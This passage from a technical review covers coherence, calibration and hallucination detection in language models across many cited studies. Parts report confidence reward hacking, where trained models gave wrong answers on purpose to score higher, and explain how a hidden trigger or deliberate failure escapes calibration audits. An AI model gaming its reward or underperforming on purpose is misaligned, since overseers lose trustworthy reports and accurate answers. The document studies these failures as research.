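The joint prompt might still improve the forecast within the session. A model that has to divide 100 percent among four ranges may revise its first estimate for one range if that estimate leaves too little for the others. The joint answers would then show what the model can forecast when it considers all the ranges, and the separate answers would show what it forecasts without doing so. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that training could encourage models to consider related events even when a user asks about only one.

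Brier scores could help distinguish these cases. A tester could score the joint answers, the separate answers, and the separate answers after projecting them onto the nearest coherent forecast. If the joint answers were more accurate than the projected ones, the model would have done more than make its answers coherent. Andrews and Sarkar compare the prompts only by profit, so their experiment doesn't settle this.

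Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, made a related comparison with newer models. In one item, a man spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a bird guide. The models estimated the probability that such a man has an unlikely job, and the probability that he has that job and also belongs to a birdwatching club. The second probability can't exceed the first. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the combined statement 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher, relative to the single one, when they gave the two estimates in separate sessions than when they gave both in the same session.

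In separate sessions, Sonnet and Gemini at its higher reasoning setting already rated the combined statement as less likely on average, as they should. The joint prompt moved it further down, which does not mean that the prompt removed many contradictions. Jhang also notes that a joint prompt changes two things at once, since it makes the rule visible and puts the answers in the same reply. In another experiment, the models judged three options, exactly one of which was true. Having them answer jointly and rescaling the answers to sum to 1 reduced one measure of error but brought no confirmed gain in accuracy.

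A developer who needs consistent probabilities has good reason to ask the model for them together, while a tester looking for inconsistencies should ask for each one separately. Comparing the two sets of answers is a useful held-out check because it shows how much the model's answer to a question depends on whether related questions are asked alongside it.

### Frontier models and the law of total probability

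Potash tested seven frontier models in October 2026 on a rule that requires more than subtraction. The law of total probability says that

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z),$$

where $z$ runs over the possible states of some hidden cause. Potash chose this rule because LawZero's Scientist AI, described earlier, relies on averaging over possible explanations, and wanted to know whether ordinary models already satisfy it.

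In one test item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85 percent of the time, and careless ones 55 percent. The model sees how often each source was right in the past and has to infer which kind it is. The records imply a probability of 0.258 that one source, a newspaper, is careful. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307.

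Potash asked the model for these five numbers in separate sessions, then compared its direct answer for the plant with the answer implied by the other four. The residual is the difference between those two answers in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, a scale on which a change from 1 to 2 percent is about as large as one from 33 to 50 percent. Near 50 percent, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

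To separate noise from persistent incoherence, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Residuals of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 average zero and suggest instability, while 0.3, 0.25 and 0.35 suggest a lasting contradiction. Let $\bar r_i$ be the average residual for question set $i$, and $\sigma^2$ the typical variance between wordings. An average of three readings still contains a third of that variance, so the size of the persistent part is

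$$\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2}-\sigma^2/3},$$

or zero if the number under the root is negative.

| Model | Average residual | Persistent part | Noise from rewording | Error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
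| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The two most coherent models violated the law by less than 2 percentage points on average, and Haiku by about 6. Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, but GLM's violations mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several wordings would help, while Gemini's stayed in the same direction on each question. DeepSeek satisfied the law almost exactly on most items and consistently violated it on a few. Its persistent part exceeds its average residual because squaring gives those large violations more weight. The persistent part was reliably above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, but the estimates are rough because they come from only 57 items.

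The direction of the persistent errors varied by item, so subtracting a fixed amount from a model's answers would not remove them. Longer reasoning did not help either. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900. Within each model, the wording of a question that led to more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers than the other wordings.

Simple checks would have missed nearly all of this. Every model's probabilities for the states of the hidden cause typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. The models also did well when the context stated every number and the task was a plain calculation. The largest residuals came from items that described the sources only in words and combined several claims into one. On those items, Haiku's residuals averaged 0.80 and Gemini's averaged 0.64.

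### What a residual says about error

Within each model, answers with larger residuals tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a residual of at most 0.1. Each comparison is within one model, so differences in overall ability can't explain this pattern, though they might in the studies that compare forecasters.

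Part of this correlation is mechanical. The residual is the gap between two estimates of the same quantity, so it can't exceed the sum of their errors. If the direct answer and the implied answer are 0.6 apart, their errors must add up to at least 0.6. If the two errors were independent, equally large on average and normally distributed, the size of the residual would still have a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the size of the direct answer's error, because that error is one of the residual's two components. The observed correlations are all higher, but the lowest are not much higher.

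Even though the link between residual and error is mechanical, a tester with no answer key can use large residuals to choose which answers to check. Small residuals don't show that answers are accurate, because the inequality works in only one direction. Answers with residuals of at most 0.1 still had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41, partly because the models and the test's author attach different numbers to words like "usually".

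Kato's proof that incoherence never shows which answer is wrong applies here too, since the sign of the residual shows only which estimate is higher. Potash could locate the errors because the test items had known answers. When Gemini's residual was large, its direct answer was usually worse, with an average error of 1.68 against 1.25 for the implied answer. For Haiku, the direct answer was better, at 0.89 against 1.41. DeepSeek's direct answers were also better, and its mistakes lay mainly in judging the hidden cause. A rule of trusting the implied answer over the direct one would therefore improve accuracy for one model and reduce it for another. Across all items, the implied answer was closer to the truth less than half the time for every model.

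## What calibration shows and what it misses

A tester who has the right answers can check a model's probabilities directly, usually by measuring calibration. Because calibration is an average over many cases, it can miss contradictions within individual cases. Correcting either miscalibration or incoherence can also introduce the other.

### Calibration error and temperature scaling

To measure calibration, a tester sorts a model's answers into bins of similar confidence. In each bin, the tester compares the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

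$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $m$. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of them (75 percent) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 22 of them (55 percent) are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

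Temperature scaling corrects this kind of overconfidence with a single number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that many modern networks were overconfident, and it made temperature scaling a standard method. The developer divides every raw score by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax, choosing the $T$ that maximizes the probability of the right answers in a labelled set. On a yes/no question, setting $T=2$ replaces the odds with their square root. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. A confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.55. Both now match the observed frequencies, and the ECE falls almost to zero.

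The correction doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, however. This ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that ranking by confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. In this example, AUROC is 0.61 before and after the correction. The correction brings average confidence closer to accuracy and improves the Brier score from 0.226 to 0.212, but it doesn't help users pick out the wrong answers.

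### Calibrated on each question form, incoherent on every case

Suppose 60 of 100 cases are A. If asked "Is it A?", a forecaster always gives a probability of 0.6. If asked "Is it not A?", the forecaster gives 0.7 on 50 cases, of which 35 are not A, and 0.1 on the other 50, of which 5 are not A.

| | First 50 cases | Other 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it A?" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Is it not A?" | 0.7 | 0.1 |
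| Sum | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Actual share of A | 30% | 90% |
| "Is it A?" after projection | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The calibration error is zero on both question forms, yet the two answers never sum to 1. Their sums average 1, as calibration requires.

The contradiction also shows that the forecaster is wasting information. Its answers to the second question distinguish between cases that get the same answer to the first. If the forecaster used that information for both questions, its answers to "is it A?" would be 0.3 and 0.9, and their Brier score would fall from 0.24 to 0.15.

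Projection, which replaces each pair with the nearest coherent one, recovers only part of this. It improves accuracy, lowering the sum of the two Brier scores from 0.39 to 0.345, but makes calibration worse. Both question forms now have a calibration error of 0.15, since the forecaster gives A a probability of 0.45 where 30 percent of cases are A and 0.75 where 90 percent are.

A calibration correction can break coherence. Suppose exactly one of three labels applies, and a model asked a separate yes/no question about each gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Temperature scaling each answer separately with $T=2$ changes these to about 0.50, 0.40 and 0.33, which sum to 1.23 instead of 1. A developer can avoid this by scaling a single distribution over all three labels, then adding the relevant probabilities to answer each question.

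In a stricter test, which Kato calls joint calibration, the tester groups cases by all the related answers at once. In the example, the pair 0.6 and 0.7 occurs only on the first 50 cases, where 30 percent are A, so the answer of 0.6 is off by 0.3. A jointly calibrated forecaster must be coherent on every case, because both answers equal observed frequencies in the same group.

### Six checks on one model

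In a 2026 workshop paper, Matta and colleagues measured both the calibration and the coherence of Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. They used 1,500 short factual questions, a set of two-step questions, and pairs of paraphrased questions. They compared several ways of estimating the model's confidence, including asking it for the probability that its answer was right and counting how many of 16 sampled replies agreed.

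| | Stated confidence | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (root mean square) | 0.778 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.825 |
| Distance of total confidence from 1 | 5.055 | 0 by construction |
| Deviation from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| More confident on the whole question than on its second step | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Change in confidence after a paraphrase | 0.025 | 0.163 |

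The product rule is the conditional check described earlier, applied to the two steps of a question. Stated confidence seems to do well on this check and the two below it, but only because it was nearly always close to 1, and 1 × 1 = 1. These high values also produced the large violation in the third row. If six conflicting answers each get a confidence near 1, the total is near 6 instead of 1, a violation of about 5.

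The 31 percent figure needs qualification because a coherent model can fail this check. The researchers supply the correct answer to the first step, which may contradict the model's own answer. Suppose a model assigns a 90 percent probability to Smith being a film's director, and is nearly certain that Smith was born in Leeds. It should then assign about 90 percent to the director having been born in Leeds. If the tester reveals that the director was Jones, and the model has no information about Jones's birthplace, that probability should fall.

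Sampling noise also contributes. If the true rate of agreement were 80 percent on both questions, 16 samples of each would show more agreement on the whole question about 40 percent of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that noise is not the cause, because one of the violations they measured increased when they took more samples, but that violation was sensitivity to paraphrase.

Their abstract states that common interventions lowered calibration error and left structural violations unchanged. The detailed results, from smaller tests on other models, are more mixed:

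- Asking an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason step by step lowered its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. The deviation from the product rule also fell, from 0.244 to 0.144, while sensitivity to paraphrase barely changed.
- A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with extra reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer, had a calibration error of 0.325, compared with 0.365 for the original. But its deviation from the product rule was 15 percent larger, and its AUROC was 0.498 instead of 0.591.
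- Increasing the number of samples from 4 to 16 lowered calibration error from 0.436 to 0.339 and raised sensitivity to paraphrase from 0.438 to 0.508.

When calibration improved, coherence sometimes improved, sometimes stayed the same and sometimes got worse. Calibration error is therefore a poor substitute for a coherence test, though the two may still be related.

A perfect calibration score can mean little. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smaller models, had a calibration error of 0.000 for stated confidence, apparently because it got every question wrong and always stated a confidence of zero.

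### How post-training affects confidence

Models that have only learned to predict text are often fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when they improve accuracy. One reason is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward guessing. Another cause, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), is that instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers.

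Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has a similar effect. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. On one competition set, its average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. These are the averages over five benchmarks:

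| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

The ECE improved because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. The overconfidence measure, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, got worse. It is larger than the ECE, which is impossible under the paper's formula, so the researchers probably averaged over those bins alone. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who tracked only ECE would have missed both changes.

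The training method affects calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than fine-tuning on example answers did, but left models overconfident. Fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data.

### Rewarding calibration

Developers can instead make calibration part of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

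$$R=\text{correct}-(q-\text{correct})^2,$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $q=p$. The expected reward is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The reward therefore encourages both accuracy and calibration.

Under the Brier penalty alone, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. If it has probability $p$ of being right and reports $p$ as its confidence, its expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, or −0.25 at even odds. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero gets 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking". Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always prevent it. If the penalty is logarithmic, the expected reward for an honest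 attempt is $p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65, so a deliberately wrong answer still scores higher on those questions. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with rewards of this kind selectively gave wrong answers on purpose on practical datasets.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

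| | Ordinary reward | Ordinary reward plus second model | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| ECE on other datasets | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| AUROC on other datasets | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Most of the improvement in Brier score requires no ability to tell right answers from wrong. With the ordinary reward, the model stated a confidence close to 100 percent almost every time. Always stating 63 percent instead would give a Brier score of about 0.23, enough for about 0.14 of the 0.16 improvement. The rise in AUROC shows that the stated confidence also became a better guide to which answers were right.

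Much of that information was already in the model. Under the ordinary reward, the average token probability of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the new stated confidence. On the familiar task, the calibration reward may mainly have taught the model to report a distinction it could already make. On other datasets, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.68 for the new stated confidence, so the calibration reward may have improved more than the model's reporting there.

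The calibration reward also improved coherence, although it wasn't designed to. On the training task, the model's confidences in different answers to the same question summed to nearly 1. On other datasets, they summed to more than 1, but the sum was closer to 1 than with the ordinary reward.

It is less clear whether calibration rewards reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the changes that most improve an overconfident model's accuracy conflict with those that most improve its calibration. In their tests, the reward from Damani and colleagues lowered accuracy on one competition set from 40.0 to 32.8 percent, but that set has only 30 problems, and the average loss over five benchmarks was 0.9 points. Ma and colleagues' own method, which rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, reached 60.8 percent accuracy with an ECE of 0.128.

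### Errors that cancel and multicalibration

A model can be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, so that the errors cancel in the average. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from answers about computer security. Answers with a confidence between 70 and 80 percent seemed well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1 percent and an accuracy of 74.7 percent. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0 percent were right, compared with 90.6 percent of the rest. The average confidence was about 76 percent in both groups.

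Calibration can also vary by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3 had an average ECE of 4.6 percent in English and 23.1 percent in other languages. A test made up mostly of English questions would give a low ECE that is of little use to people using other languages.

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even where groups overlap. A common algorithm starts from existing confidences and a set of labelled answers:

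1. For each group and each level of confidence, compare the confidence with the share of answers that are right.
2. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by how many answers it covers.
3. Replace the confidence there with the observed share.
4. Repeat until every group's error is small.

Each replacement lowers the Brier score. In the computer-security example, the two groups would get confidences of about 0.50 and 0.91 instead of 0.76. Unlike temperature scaling, this changes how the answers rank by confidence, because it adds information about which group each belongs to, but it does not change the model that wrote the answers.

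Fedorova and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with four sets of questions. Adding groups based on the model's written reasoning to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0 percent. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that does not need a list of protected groups and is part of hundreds of models in use at Meta.

When calibration is checked on a fixed list of groups, errors can still cancel within each group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, therefore trained a network to find regions where a model is consistently over- or underconfident. Their method, which still needs labelled answers, found such regions often but not everywhere across twelve language models and four benchmarks.

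The answers to a related question can also serve as groups. In the earlier example, the answers to "is it not A?" divide the cases into two groups. Multicalibrating "is it A?" over these groups would change 0.6 to 0.3 in one group and 0.9 in the other, which removes the contradiction and gives the more accurate answers that projection did not produce. Unlike projection, this repair needs labels.

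### Calibration as evidence for guarantees and audits

A low calibration error before a repair does not guarantee that the repaired answers will be well calibrated. Developers who build coherence into AI systems therefore need to measure calibration again after the repair, separately for each question form.

An incoherence audit can sometimes disprove a claim of calibration without any labels. TypeSafe's documentation calls Jev calibrated. An earlier version of the documentation also advised users not to expect separate answers to obey arithmetic rules, and gave an example in which the probabilities for a question and its negation summed to 1.19. Kato points out that this advice need not contradict the claim of calibration. But Li and colleagues found that Jev was biased towards single labels, with an average probability of 0.380 instead of 0.333, so its calibration error on those questions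 was at least 0.047.

Kato developed more powerful bounds of this kind and applied them to four predictors, including Jev, on two datasets. Seven of the eight combinations passed the pilot stage, and all seven showed some miscalibration in the final tests, with lower bounds from 0.029 to 0.194.

Auditors can also claim too much by reporting the distance from coherence as the calibration error. In one of Kato's examples, the answers are on average 3/16 away from coherence, but the ordinary calibration error could be as low as 1/16, so reporting 3/16 would overstate what the auditor had proved by a factor of three.

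### Rare and deliberate misbehaviour

A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may be poorly calibrated in situations that were not tested. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B trivia questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answers. Its expected calibration error rose from 6.4 percent on the first answer to 26.4 percent on the second. On average across three datasets, the model went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7 percent of the conversations in which its confidence rose.

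Rare failures barely affect the average calibration error, even when the test includes them. Suppose a hidden trigger makes a model give false answers with a confidence of 0.99, and the trigger appears in 10 of 10,000 test questions. Those answers can add at most about 0.001 to the ECE, far less than the ECE of 0.03 that Damani and colleagues achieved with their calibration reward. Multicalibration would expose the failure if the questions with the trigger formed one of its groups, but a tester would have to know about the trigger to define that group.

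Calibration measures whether a model's stated confidence matches its results, not whether it tried to answer correctly, so a model can fail on purpose without any calibration error. A model that deliberately answers wrongly every time and states a confidence of zero is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that deliberately fails half the time and states a confidence of 0.5.

Some harmful behaviour doesn't involve wrong answers. A model that helps someone write malicious software may correctly predict that the software will work. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that calibration should be a primary goal of training, but say that improving calibration does not necessarily improve alignment, or vice versa. None of the calibration experiments described here used model organisms, so they don't directly show how well calibrated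 a deliberately misaligned model would be.

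## Checking factual claims for contradiction

Most answers to factual questions are sentences rather than probabilities. Testers can still look for contradictions by asking the same question several times, asking logically related questions, or comparing an answer with a source document. Developers can also rule out some errors in advance, for example by letting a model cite only documents that exist.

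### Measuring the spread of repeated answers

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, looks for hallucinations by sampling several more responses to the same prompt and measuring how much they contradict the first. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the idea is that responses based on knowledge agree with each other more often than guesses do.

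Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a related method in *Nature*. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with random sampling.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France.
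3. Compute the share $p_k$ of the answers that falls in each group $k$.
4. Measure the spread of the shares by their entropy.

The published method can also weight the groups by the model's own probabilities. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the simpler version, which needs only the text of the answers:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

If ten answers split into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the entropy is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all of them are wrong.

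Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might sometimes name the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They say the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, such as when it has learned a common misconception from its training data.

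Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, where guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary entropy, which treats two wordings of the same answer as different answers, reached 0.691.

The grouping step can create disagreement where none exists. In one example, the question was when BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service. Some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two kinds of answer in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. With three answers, even a split of one and two gives an entropy of 0.64.

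Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they include. For biographies of 21 people, the researchers used a language model to split each text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the answers across each claim's questions.

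Newer results are less favourable to sampling. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. These are some of the AUROC scores for question answering:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
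| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MIND, a probe of internal activations | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled answers | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Part of the drop from 0.790 may come from the test, which used five samples instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions. Even so, the token probabilities of a single answer did better than either sampling method on all four models, and they require no extra answers. Sampling is still useful when a hosted model returns only text, because the other three methods in the table need probabilities or activations.

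### One set of samples, two uses

Majority voting starts from the same samples but returns only the most common answer. If ten samples split 5, 3 and 2, the user sees the answer that five gave, just as if all ten had agreed. A developer can therefore use the same samples to audit the model, by reporting how the answers split, or to produce a single answer, by discarding the split. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) contrasts the two uses, describing semantic entropy as detection and its own redundant runs as a guarantee of reliable outputs.

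What voting guarantees is one answer, and whether that answer is right depends on the model. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, analyses questions with two possible answers. If each run is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

$$q^3+3q^2(1-q).$$

For $q=0.6$ this is 0.648, and with eleven votes it rises to 0.753. For $q=0.4$ it is 0.352, and with eleven votes it falls to 0.247. More votes make the more likely answer win more often, whether it is right or wrong. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that with enough samples the right answer loses to any wrong answer that is more probable.

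Real question sets mix easy and hard questions, so average accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. In one of Liu's examples, a single run is right 80 percent of the time on three fifths of the questions and 30 percent on the rest, or 60 percent overall. Accuracy reaches 62.4 percent with three votes and 63.0 percent with five, then falls back towards 60 percent, because voting eventually gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong.

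The vote counts would still help here. With many votes, the easy questions split about 80 to 20 and the hard ones about 70 to 30, which gives entropies of 0.50 and 0.61. A developer could use the counts to tell the two groups apart and send the narrower wins to a person for checking, but could not do this with the winning answers alone.

Unanimous answers can also be unreliable. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* presented the same choices in eight orders and found that voting corrected few of Jev's errors. Among open imitations of Jev, answers that stayed the same in all eight orders were right only 30.2 to 66.3 percent of the time, depending on the model.

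### Self-consistent errors

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. It classed an error as self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning as that answer, and as inconsistent otherwise.

They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The self-consistent share of all errors therefore grows with model size. If a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors and a large one makes 100 of each, the share rises from a quarter to a half. Resampling then misses a larger share of the large model's errors, even though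 that model is more accurate.

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the models and both sets of questions.

| | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
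| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition. The researchers selected errors on which all the samples agreed, so the entropy of these errors is close to 0. Some right answers have higher entropy, which is why the score can fall below 0.5. The drop for the other methods is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. A model's activations contain some sign of these errors, but a weaker one than for inconsistent errors.

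A second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The researchers had the second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. The larger Llama model's activations alone reached 0.874, so most of that gain came from having a stronger model read the answer.

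These probes were trained on the same type of error and need labelled examples. The 9.6 percent figure also comes from comparing a model with a much larger one, which probably shares fewer of its errors than a model of similar size and training would. Both models may repeat a misconception that is common in the text they both learned from.

Within a long answer, one error can make later errors more consistent. If a biography names the wrong university, the model may then reliably choose a professor from that university. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28 to 34 percent lower entropy than the first in a run, and they were nearly four times as common. A detector that flags claims above a fixed entropy threshold would therefore tend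 to miss the more common kind.

False claims also cluster more in larger models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. But larger models can still make fewer errors overall. On one set of questions, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1 percent in the smallest model to 75.2 percent in one with 32 billion parameters. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable therefore applies only to how their errors spread.

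### Negated, joined and reversed questions

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may still contradict it when asked a different question. If a model accepts a statement, it should reject the negation. If it accepts "A" and accepts "B", it should accept "A and B", and if it rejects both, it should reject "A or B". Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues tested whether models follow such rules in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2024). *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports one of their examples, in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?"

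Fine-tuning raised consistency by 14 percent on average, but Ghosh and colleagues distinguish consistency from correctness. A belief store with a solver can use the same rules to test answers and to change them.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions and four variants of each. One asks "Is it true that cats are mammals?", and a variant asks "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" In April 2026 they put these to several models:

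| | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Some drop is inevitable when five answers must all be right. If GPT-5.4-mini had been 98.9 percent accurate on each version, with independent errors, it would have got all five right about 94.6 percent of the time. The rest of the drop came mainly from changes to the sentence's logical form. The model passed 98.7 percent of tests that only put the sentence in the passive voice, but 84.6 percent of those with a double negation and 72.4 percent of those with a contrapositive, which turns "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

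Gu and Chen call the second column consistency, but it measures accuracy under rewording, because a model that gave five consistent but wrong answers would fail. The difference matters for GPT-5.4. When it was set to reason for longer, its score on nested negations rose from 50 to 94 percent and its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92 to 20 percent, leaving its total unchanged. It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" on 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some". An audit without an answer key might miss much of this, since a model can consistently give that answer to both a statement and its negation.

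The effect of model size on how models handle negation may have changed. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that larger models of that time were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, but GPT-5.4 handled double negations better than GPT-5.4-mini.

Testers can also vary what they ask the model to assume. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) asks a model for reasons assuming a claim is true, then for reasons assuming it is false, and compares the two sets with an entailment model. Given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a well-informed model names Canberra both times, but a model that had learned the error could name Sydney just as consistently.

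### Comparing a text with its source

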